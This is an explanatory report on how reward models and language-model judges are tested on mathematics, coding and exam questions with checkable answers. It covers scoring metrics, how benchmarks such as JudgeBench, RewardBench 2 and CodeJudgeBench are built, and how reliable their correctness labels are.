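# Testing reward models on problems with checkable answers, and whether a judge can verify what it cannot solve

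## Reward models, judges and checkable answers

A reward model is a trained model that takes a question and a response and returns a number, with a higher number meaning a better response. A judge is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that assesses a response by writing a verdict, usually after some written reasoning. Developers use both to choose the best-scoring of several responses to a question, or to train another model to produce responses that score well. In either case nobody has checked most of the responses, so a scoring mistake directly affects the answer a user receives or the behaviour of the newly trained model.

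Testers can measure a judge's mistakes on mathematics problems, programming tasks and exam questions because the answers can be checked. The tester has the right answer, or a set of tests that correct code must pass, but shows the judge only the question and a response. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that agree with the answer or the tests.

### How a reward model learns to score

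Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Developers add a small final layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They then train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which somebody preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, traces the standard recipe to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

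$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual preference, so it is 0.31 if people preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both does not change the result. A Bradley-Terry score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt, and does not mean "probably correct". Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from single responses labelled "correct" or "incorrect" and output a probability of correctness. This makes 0.5 a natural cut-off for accepting a response, whereas with a Bradley-Terry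 model the tester has to choose one.

A reward model trained on human preferences learns what people like, and correctness is only part of that. If developers keep the Bradley-Terry formula but build every training pair from one correct and one incorrect solution, the scores should track correctness more closely.

### Judges, checkers and reference answers

A judge needs instructions but no special training. Lambert reproduces a prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat systems, in which the model must compare two responses to a user's question, ignoring their order, their length and the assistants' names. It must explain its judgment briefly and end with a fixed label for A, B or a tie. Other judges read one response at a time and end with "correct" or "incorrect".

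The written reasoning has practical advantages. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reader can inspect the rationale, and that a developer can use more computation on a hard case by collecting several verdicts and taking the majority. Judges and reward models overlap, though. Some developers ask a language model whether a solution is right and use the probability it assigns to the word "yes" as a score. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, a test of judges on hard questions, describe the two fields as gradually converging. The simplest way to distinguish them is by output, since a reward model gives a number and a judge gives a written verdict.

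Either can assess a solution as a whole or, as a process reward model does, score each step.

A larger difference is what information the judge is given. If it has the reference answer, meaning the answer that the tester holds to be right, it only has to check whether the response reaches the same answer. Often a simple program can do this. Such a program is called a checker, as is one that runs code against tests or applies the rules of Sudoku to a filled-in grid. Checkers can misjudge some answers. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a rule that compares text will treat as different answers.

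Reference-free judging is harder than judging with a reference answer, because the judge has only the question and the response. It is also the kind of judging that matters in practice, since a developer who had the reference answer would hardly need a judge. Some prompts, including one that Tan and colleagues used, tell the judge to write its own answer before it looks at the responses. This is still reference-free judging, because the judge's own answer may be wrong.

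### Why test on questions with known answers

Many earlier tests of judges measured agreement with human preference. Tan and colleagues argue that this works only when the questions are easy. Crowd workers with limited time cannot reliably check a mathematical proof or a piece of code, and they may favour the longer or more plausible response. A judge could then score well by making the same mistakes. Labels based on reference answers do not depend on anyone's preference.

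Relying on checkable answers narrows the range of questions a test can cover. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested judges on mathematics, exam knowledge and logical reasoning, and they expect their findings to carry over to any domain where correctness can be reliably defined and checked. That seems reasonable, but much of what people ask language models for, such as advice or a well-written letter, falls outside those domains.

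The method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI group collected 8,500 school mathematics problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. They trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier and this report calls a reward model, to predict the label. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model using this selection method slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

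Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator (the model that writes the solutions) and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a hint that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly. The suspicion that a verifier can give useful scores without real checking therefore dates from the start of the method.

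One of their problems is short enough to keep at hand. Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? Here are two of the solutions that their models wrote, slightly tidied:

- **Correct.** Let Brad's share be x. Jeff gets 4x. Together that is 5x = 100, so x = 20, and Jeff gets 80 dollars.
- **Incorrect.** Let Brad's share be x. Jeff gets 4x. Together that is 5x = 100, so x = 25, and Jeff gets 100 dollars.

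The incorrect solution sets up the right equation but makes a mistake in one division. A reader can reject it without solving the problem, because if Jeff gets 100 dollars, nothing is left for Brad. The smaller verifier failed even that sort of check on this problem, ranking first a solution that gave Brad the whole 100 dollars and Jeff another 400. A checker checks only the final answer, so it would pass a solution by someone who divided 100 by 4, wrote down 20 by mistake and multiplied by 4 to get 80.

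Two questions follow. How accurate is the judge? And can it be accurate on problems that it cannot solve itself?

The second question also requires measuring solving accuracy, which is how often a model gets the right answer when asked the question directly. Tan and colleagues compared the two abilities in several 2024 models. Overall, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the correct response in 56.6% of pairs and solved 54.6% of the underlying problems. It judged better than it solved in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%), but worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%). The percentages are not directly comparable, because a judge choosing between two responses can be right by luck far more often than a solver can. Similar averages also don't show whether the judge fails on the same problems as the solver.

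### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a generator answers the Jeff and Brad problem eight times and gets it right four times. A reward model scores the correct responses 2.4, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.2, and the incorrect ones 1.1, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.3.

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct response gets the higher score. If the tester pairs the responses in the order just listed, the reward model is right on all four pairs. If the tester reverses the order of the incorrect responses, the correct response that scored 0.2 is paired with an incorrect one that scored 1.1, and accuracy drops to 75%. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends on how the tester chose the pairs as well as on the scores.

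Many judges tend to favour whichever response comes first (or second). Tan and colleagues therefore showed each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a judge as right only if it picked the correct response both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. This rule is strict enough that a judge tossing a coin each time would pass on a quarter of the pairs, not half. With a bare prompt, the small open model Mistral-7B chose response A in 624 of 700 trials and scored 7.4%.

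The rule also makes judges look worse next to reward models, which score each response separately and so aren't affected by order. The best reward model in that test reached 64.3%. The best judge among those fine-tuned for the task, from the company Skywork, reached 57.4%, but its verdict changed with the order on 18.3% of the pairs. On each of those pairs it was right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy over single trials is 66.6%, higher than the reward model's. The strict rule is defensible, because a verdict that depends on order is a real defect, but comparing 57.4% with 64.3% is partly a comparison of two scoring rules.

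When the judge gives a verdict on each response by itself, the tester needs two numbers. The **true positive rate** is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and the **true negative rate** is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. **Balanced accuracy** is their average. A reward model needs a cut-off score before any of these exist. With the eight scores above, three cut-offs give:

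| Accept if the score is above | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 75% |
| 1.5 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 75% |

Balanced accuracy averages the true positive and true negative rates, instead of counting right verdicts, because the mix of correct and incorrect responses is often lopsided. If 90 of 100 responses are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Its true negative rate is zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is a fairer description. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking programs that language models write, rescales balanced accuracy so that always giving the same verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

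Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can differ greatly in how often the responses they accept are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of error rates, reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepts only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. (The incorrect responses were artificial corruptions, so the 2.0% may understate how often it accepts natural errors.) Its true positive rate is 60.8%, its true negative rate 98.0%, and its balanced accuracy 79.4%. A judge with the two rates swapped would have the same balanced accuracy. If both judged 1,000 responses from a weak generator, 200 of them correct, AceMath would accept about 122 correct responses and 16 incorrect ones, so 88% of the responses it accepted would be correct. The swapped judge would accept 196 correct responses and about 314 incorrect ones, so only 38% would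 be correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, report this percentage, called precision, alongside accuracy for much the same reason.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, adds the harmonic mean of the two rates, which falls when they are far apart. AceMath's rates would give 75.0%. The swapped judge would also get 75.0%, because the harmonic mean penalises imbalance but does not show which rate is higher, so readers still need to see both rates.

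A smaller problem is that a judge sometimes gives no verdict, because it ran out of space or ignored the required format. *VerifierBench* gives no credit for a missing verdict, Zhou and colleagues count it as half right, and Lu and colleagues discard it. If a judge gives no verdict on one response in ten, its balanced accuracy is five points lower with no credit than with half credit.

**AUC** (the area under a curve that plots the two rates at every possible cut-off) doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The eight responses make 16 correct-incorrect pairs. The correct response scores higher in 13 of them and ties in one, so the AUC is 13.5/16, or 0.84. A reward model that scored at random would get about 0.5.

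For a single problem, AUC is pairwise accuracy over every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect response. Across several problems, the two measures can differ. If the correct response scores 5 and the incorrect one 4 on one problem, and they score 1 and 0 on another, pairwise accuracy within problems is 100%. But when all four responses are pooled, the correct response that scored 1 ranks below the incorrect one that scored 4, so the AUC is 0.75. Bradley-Terry training does not prevent this, because it only compares responses to the same prompt, and the general level of the scores can vary from one prompt to the next. Such a reward model can be very good at choosing among solutions to one problem but poor at deciding which solutions to accept with a single cut-off.

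## How checked answers are turned into a test

Measuring any of these accuracies requires responses already marked correct or incorrect. Writing the incorrect ones by hand is slow, and the mistakes people invent may not resemble the ones models make. Most testers therefore generate responses with a language model and use a checker to mark each one correct or incorrect.

### From exam questions to pairs

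To build the knowledge part of JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. GPT-4o answered every question several times, and a checker compared each answer with the reference answer. Each pair in the test needed one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, so the researchers discarded every question that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time. This left 347 of the 1,400 questions, from which they drew 11 pairs per subject, or 154 in all.

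Discarding removed three-quarters of the questions, and it did not remove them at random. Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each try. The chance that $k$ tries include at least one correct and one incorrect response is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With five tries, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect response is 94% for a question the generator gets right half the time, but only 23% for one it gets right 95% or 5% of the time. The questions kept are therefore mostly ones the generator answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues intended this, because they expected a model that cannot answer a question consistently to have trouble telling its own correct responses from its incorrect ones.

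A test built from pairs leaves out questions that the generator always gets right or always gets wrong. This loses little if the judge is used for best-of-N selection, where a developer keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, because the choice makes no difference when all N are correct or all are wrong. The omission matters more if the judge has to accept or reject single responses, because it will be given responses to questions that the generator always gets wrong, and it should reject all of them.

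The checker can also spoil a pair by rejecting a right answer over its format, as in the "120 minutes" example. A judge can then identify the response marked wrong by noticing its format. Tan and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, extract and mark each answer, and dropped the responses on which it disagreed with the checker.

### Choices that differ between benchmarks

Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate all 350 pairs, which cover exam knowledge (154), reasoning puzzles (98), competition mathematics (56) and programming (42). With several generators, the weaker ones might make mistakes that are too easy to spot. A judge might also recognise a generator's style, or favour responses written by its own model. Using one generator also kept the lengths close, with correct responses averaging 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and incorrect ones 561.

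Each item in *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The benchmark's reasoning section has two sources. According to Tan and colleagues, PRM-Math pairs correct mathematical solutions with incorrect ones, and HumanEvalPack pairs correct code with buggy code.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted only errors that models had made on their own. They objected that testers often produce rejected responses by altering good ones, which affects what the errors look like. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has one part based on human votes and another based on correctness. The correctness part draws on five existing tests: MMLU-Pro, MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Each of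 four models answered up to 500 prompts per test, 32 times per prompt.

Frick and colleagues also kept a question only if between 10% and 90% of its 32 responses were correct (4 to 28 responses), with some exceptions for tests with few answer options. They worried about lucky guesses. On a question with ten options, a model that guesses blindly will be right about three times in 32, and those three "correct" responses may contain nonsense. After a final random draw, the correctness part had 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

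Besides comparing pairs of responses, Frick and colleagues plotted how often the reward model's top choice is correct as the number of candidates per question grows from 1 to 32. A perfect reward model's curve rises steadily, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct response. On MBPP-Plus, many reward models' curves turned downward, because a larger sample was also more likely to contain an incorrect response that the reward model scored too highly.

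They also computed AUC, after rescaling the scores within each question so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Rescaling fixes the problem with pooled AUC described earlier, where scores run higher on one question than on another. But it also hides those differences, so a reward model that needs a different cut-off for every question can still get an excellent AUC.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) moved from two responses per prompt to four, one correct and three incorrect. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from real users, which reward models are less likely to have seen in training. Real users do not supply reference answers, so for the 183 mathematics and science prompts, the team took the answer most sampled responses gave as a first guess, then checked every example by hand. Another 160 prompts carry a precise instruction, such as answering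 without the letter u, and a program checks whether the response obeys it. The factuality labels are weaker evidence of correctness because they come from two language models that agreed with each other, so a judge's score there partly measures its agreement with those models.

One of the six parts, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, it gets both kinds of credit, since the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4.

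*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses pairs but has many more of them, 5,352 from 1,055 programming-contest problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. The judge compares two programs in 2,103 pairs, two attempted repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and two test cases in 840. For the repairs, it also sees the faulty program and the error message. Each test case has an input and a claimed output, and the judge must say which output is right. It cannot run any code. Several models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, wrote the responses, and the team reported results separately for some of them.

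### What a guesser would score

A score of 60% is nearly worthless on some of these tests and quite good on others, because random guessing earns a different score under each scoring rule.

| Benchmark | What must happen for a correct verdict | Random guessing scores |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | The correct response beats one incorrect response | 50% |
| JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues: reward models | The same | 50% |
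| JudgeBench: judges | The judge picks the correct response in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other | 25% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, by Frick and colleagues: pairs | The correct response beats one incorrect response | 50% |
| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, apart from Ties | The correct response beats three incorrect ones | 25% |
| CodeJudgeBench, by Jiang and colleagues | The judge picks the correct response, averaged over both orders | 50% |

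The 25% for JudgeBench is the score of the coin-tossing judge described earlier, but other uninformed judges score differently. A judge that always picks the first response scores zero. A judge that picks A, B or a tie at random scores 33%, because it is right in both orders with probability 1/9, and right in one order and calls a tie in the other with probability 2/9. A judge that relies on an irrelevant but stable feature, such as a confident tone, gives the same verdict in both orders and scores about 50%.

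Tan and colleagues give 50% as the random baseline, so they describe GPT-4o with a bare prompt, which scored 50.9%, as no better than guessing. That description is fair if GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent, but much too harsh if its verdicts were inconsistent. Some judges did behave as if they were guessing at random. JudgeLM-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, scored 25.1% and gave inconsistent verdicts on 59.7% of the pairs.

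How a judge guesses also affects how it compares with reward models. GPT-4o reached 56.6% with a better prompt. If it tossed coins on the pairs it didn't know, it knew the answer to 42% of them all. By the same reasoning, the best reward model knew the answer to 29%, since it scored 64.3% on a test where guessing scores 50%. If GPT-4o instead guessed consistently when it didn't know, it knew the answer to only 13%, well behind the reward model.

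Accuracy also depends on how the tester counts ties. Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program separately from one to five. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave the correct program the higher score in 46.1% of pairs and the incorrect one in 7.3%, and scored them equally in the remaining 46.6%. Its accuracy is 46% if ties count as errors, 69% if they count as half right and 86% if the tester leaves them out. When it compared the two programs side by side, with no ties allowed, its accuracy was 76.9%.

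A rule based on response length is also a baseline worth beating, along with random guessing. Frick and colleagues included a rule that prefers the longer response, which averaged 46% over their five tests but scored 31% on the programming test. A rule preferring the shorter program would therefore have scored about 69% on that test, barring ties in length, better than all but one of the 15 reward models and prompted judges in the same comparison. Each of those pairs came from a single generator, as in JudgeBench, so using one generator evidently does not guarantee that correct and incorrect responses will be equally long.

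### One correct answer among many

Pairwise accuracy looks less impressive once there are several wrong answers to beat. Take a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs, and give it one correct response and nine incorrect ones. It picks the correct response only if that response wins all nine comparisons. If errors are independent, the probability is

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

The errors are not independent, because all nine comparisons involve the same correct response. If that response gets a high score, it will probably win all nine, and if it gets a low score, it may lose several. This makes it more likely to win all nine than the formula implies. For example, if the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 90% pairwise accuracy, the correct response comes first among ten about 61% of the time. The figure for a given reward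 model depends on its scores, so a tester who cares about selection among ten should measure it directly.

Malik and colleagues emphasise that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and the same arithmetic explains part of that drop. A reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy would rank the right answer above three wrong ones 73% of the time if its errors are independent, and about 78% of the time with the bell curves. The change of format alone could therefore lower its score by 12 to 17 points, even if the questions were no harder and the errors no harder to spot.

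Jiang and colleagues measured how much a judge's accuracy on programs falls when it must prefer the correct program to every incorrect one, rather than to just one. They sampled five responses per problem. On programs written by Claude-3.7-Sonnet, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy as a judge fell from 90.5% on single pairs to 81.9% under the stricter rule. On programs Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote itself, its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 42.5%.

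The stricter rule can also separate judges that score about the same on pairs. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B, two open models of the same size, scored 72.9% and 72.4% on pairs of programs. When they had to prefer the correct program to every incorrect one written by Gemini-2.5-Pro, they scored 29.9% and 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to AceReason's stronger preference for one position. Averaging over both orders hid this preference, because such a judge regains in one order what it loses in the other.

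### Scores, and which tests are used up

JudgeBench's published results run from 2024 to early 2025. Every judge below was prompted to write its own answer before comparing the responses. The column headings give the number of pairs.

| Model | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
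| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Best reward model (Skywork, 27 billion parameters) | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |

DeepSeek-R1, o1-preview and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they account for most of the progress. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort and 80.9% at high effort. From GPT-4o to o3-mini at high effort, scores rose by 40 points on coding but only 17 on knowledge, probably because longer reasoning helps a judge trace a program but cannot supply a fact the judge never learned.

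The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59.4% and 64.3% overall. Four of them got 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, about what guessing would give. Each coding pair is worth 2.4 points, so small differences in coding scores mean little. Tan and colleagues checked whether their test was large enough by expanding the knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770. The ranking of six judges stayed the same, but individual scores moved by up to four points.

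The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when asked only for a preference and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first. On the MATH pairs that Frick and colleagues built, Claude 3.5 scored 63% with a prompt from AlpacaEval, an earlier chat benchmark, and 86% with the prompt that asks for an answer first. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges in software engineering, cites similar findings from earlier work on code, where verdicts shift with the model, task format and prompt wording.

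By the time of JudgeBench, the strongest model scored 97% on the reasoning part of the original RewardBench, which left little room to distinguish strong models. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination, because developers commonly train reward models on PRM800K, a collection of solutions with marked steps that is closely related to the benchmark's PRM-Math problems. A near-perfect score may therefore reflect memory of the solutions more than the ability to check them.

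JudgeBench's coding part is also saturated, since o3-mini got every pair right. Jiang and colleagues describe Gemini-2.5-Pro as nearly perfect on JudgeBench, but their comparison covers only code generation, so it does not show that the knowledge pairs, where o3-mini still missed a third, have become easy.

The two benchmarks from 2025 left more room for improvement when they appeared. On RewardBench 2, the best overall score was 84.1%, from a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Gemini-2.5-Pro, acting as a judge, had the best mathematics score, 89.8%, which was 12 points above the Skywork model. If errors are independent, choosing the right answer over three wrong ones 89.8% of the time corresponds to about 96.5% accuracy on pairs, so the mathematics part had less room for improvement than it appears. Precise instructions were much harder, with a best score of 66.3%.

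On CodeJudgeBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro led with an average of 82.1% over the three tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, averaged 65.6% and beat two larger models trained specifically as judges, Prometheus-14B (57.0%) and Self-Taught-70B (56.4%). Many judges scored below 50% on the hard pairs, partly because Jiang and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many strong judges got them right. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model for code, scored 49.2% on the hard pairs of programs, higher than Claude-3.7-Sonnet's 43.2%, but was well behind it on the easy ones.

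All these scores come from models released by mid-2025. Newer models probably score higher, especially in mathematics and code.

Developers still use the benchmarks, sometimes in altered form. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on written guidance for judges, drops the Ties part of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 100 examples from each remaining part to develop the guidance. It then averages three runs on the rest. The resulting score covers 1,263 prompts instead of 1,865 and is not comparable with the 84.1%.

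### Pairs from a different generator

JudgeBench could be unusually hard for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote every response in it and the test kept only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. To check this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude-3.5-Sonnet. As a judge, Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's.

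Claude leads by 8 points on GPT-4o's pairs, and GPT-4o leads by 9 on Claude's. The larger share of knowledge questions in the second set explains very little of Claude's drop. If Claude had kept its accuracy in each category, the new mix would have lowered its score only to about 63.8%. The change in GPT-4o's score is small enough to be chance.

Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude, as the stronger model, writes pairs that are generally harder to tell apart, and the other judges they tested also did worse on its pairs. Each model also seems to be at a further disadvantage when judging its own pairs. Anyone who uses JudgeBench to choose between GPT-4o and another judge is comparing them on questions selected because GPT-4o was uncertain about them.

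The differences are just as large for code. When shown only the program, Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 90.5% of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's pairs correctly, 82.8% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's and 72.9% of its own. Averaged over 12 judges, the figures were 79.5%, 69.3% and 62.1%, so most of the drop on Gemini-2.5-Pro's programs is not caused by a model judging its own work. Jiang and colleagues argue that correctness is objective and that a judge's accuracy should not depend on which model wrote the code. They suspect that judges respond to coding style or formatting.

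Another possible explanation is that the three sets of pairs cover different sets of problems, because each contains only the problems on which its generator sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A stronger generator is inconsistent on harder problems, and its failures may be subtler. Comparing the generators only on problems that appear in all three sets would remove the difference in problems, but not any difference in how subtle the failures are.

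## How reliable the correctness labels are

The labels behind all these scores contain mistakes. A checker can reject a right answer because of how it is written, or pass a faulty program because the tests never run the faulty part. It can also pass a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, which only labels on each step would reveal. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong, and then even a perfect checker gives wrong labels.

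### Matching an answer to the reference

A rule-based matcher first extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a set phrase or a box that the prompt told the generator to use. It then puts the answer and the reference into a standard form and compares them. Either step can fail. If a response to the Jeff and Brad problem ends "Jeff gets 80 dollars, so Brad gets 20", a rule that takes the last number will extract 20. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers that rules often treat as different, such as "alpha" and "α", or "one hundred" and "100". Long reasoning makes extraction harder, because a response may contain several intermediate results and abandoned answers.

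A model-based matcher is a language model that reads the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides whether the response's answer is equivalent to the reference. A general model can do this with a suitable prompt. Chen and colleagues instead trained a family of models for the task, called xVerify, on about 43,000 labelled responses. GPT-4o labelled the original responses twice. People then labelled all the original test responses, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics and the responses where GPT-4o's two labels differed.

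The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, agreed with 96.9% of the labels on the xVerify test set. Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based matcher, agreed with 65.9%. The comparison is unfair to Math-Verify, which is designed for mathematics and agreed with 86.7% of the labels on the mathematics questions. Its published scores imply that it accepted only about 3% of the correct multiple-choice responses.

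Two other teams have since tested xVerify, and both called their benchmark VerifyBench. Neither is VerifierBench, the benchmark for checking programs. For their *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from 41 sources and responses from 22 models. At least two people labelled each response, and another settled any disagreement. The set has 2,000 responses, one correct and one incorrect for each of 1,000 questions. The answers are numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and short texts, in equal shares.

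The same team built a harder set from about 1.45 million further responses. Five strong models judged them, and the team sampled from those that split the models three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 responses remained, of which 709 were incorrect.

| Matcher | xVerify test set | VerifyBench (2,000 responses) | VerifyBench-Hard (1,000 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 65.9% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
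| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | – | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Always answering "incorrect" | – | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The small xVerify model scored 14 points lower on VerifyBench than on its developers' test, while GPT-4o scored three points lower. Unfamiliar questions alone don't explain the xVerify model's drop, because it had scored 95.5% on seven question sets that Chen and colleagues kept out of its training. A matcher's accuracy on its developers' data is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on data from other sources.

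The hard set needs some care in reading. GPT-4o's 72.6% is barely better than rejecting everything, and Math-Verify probably beats it there because a matcher that leans towards rejection does well when 71% of the responses are wrong. The set is also unfair to the five models that selected it. With two or three of them wrong on every item, their average accuracy at selection could not exceed 60%. (Yan and colleagues write that the best score on the hard set was 72.4%, but their own table shows 87.9%.)

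Even good model-based matchers have trouble with some kinds of answer. On the ordinary VerifyBench, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.1% for answers with several values and 78.1% for equations. Yan and colleagues found that models often reject correct answers that list values in a different order from the reference answer or leave an expression unsimplified.

A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B answered them all, and human annotators marked 45% of its responses correct. A 9-billion-parameter xVerify model, shown only the extracted answers, agreed with the annotators on 89.1% of responses overall and 96.5% in chemistry. Since the four subjects are about equal in size, its published scores imply agreement of only about 79% in mathematics.

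Human labels are imperfect too. Agreement between the annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Some labels also depend on a convention. Li and colleagues had responses marked wrong if they derived the right result but then stated a different final answer. That is sensible for a test of final answers but would be harsh in a test of reasoning.

### Judges that overrule the reference

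A model given the reference answer may not follow it when judging a response. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they paired the genuine reference answer with a false one and prepared a candidate response matching each. The judge had to decide whether a candidate was correct according to the given reference. A judge that followed the instructions would be equally accurate with either reference.

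Most judges were much less accurate when given a false reference answer than when given the genuine one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the genuine references and 49.8% with false ones drawn at random from answers of the same type. When the false answers were plausible, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Accuracy dropped most on candidates that matched the false reference, because the judges often rejected them.

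Newer reasoning models did far better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ with random replacements, but the version trained to reason lost 13.8. Changing the prompt helped less reliably. With the same random replacements, a more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

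These effects are large, but the design exaggerates the practical problem. A random replacement can be absurd, and the experiment includes no mathematics or code. In a comparison closer to ordinary use, Lee and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the genuine reference, and used the judge's answer as the replacement. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. They conclude that the judge's prior belief causes the failures, since the drop disappeared once the replacement agreed with that belief. But the genuine reference contradicted the judge on all of these questions and apparently did little to lower accuracy. Judges may therefore overrule a reference mainly when it conflicts with something they learned firmly, and less often on questions they find difficult.

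This tendency can also hide mistakes in an answer key. If the reference answer is wrong and the matcher accepts the right response anyway, the label is correct, but the tester gets no sign that the reference needs fixing.

### Faulty tests for code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem's description and writes a code change, which must pass hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. Three software engineers screened each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

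OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the problems (59.4%).

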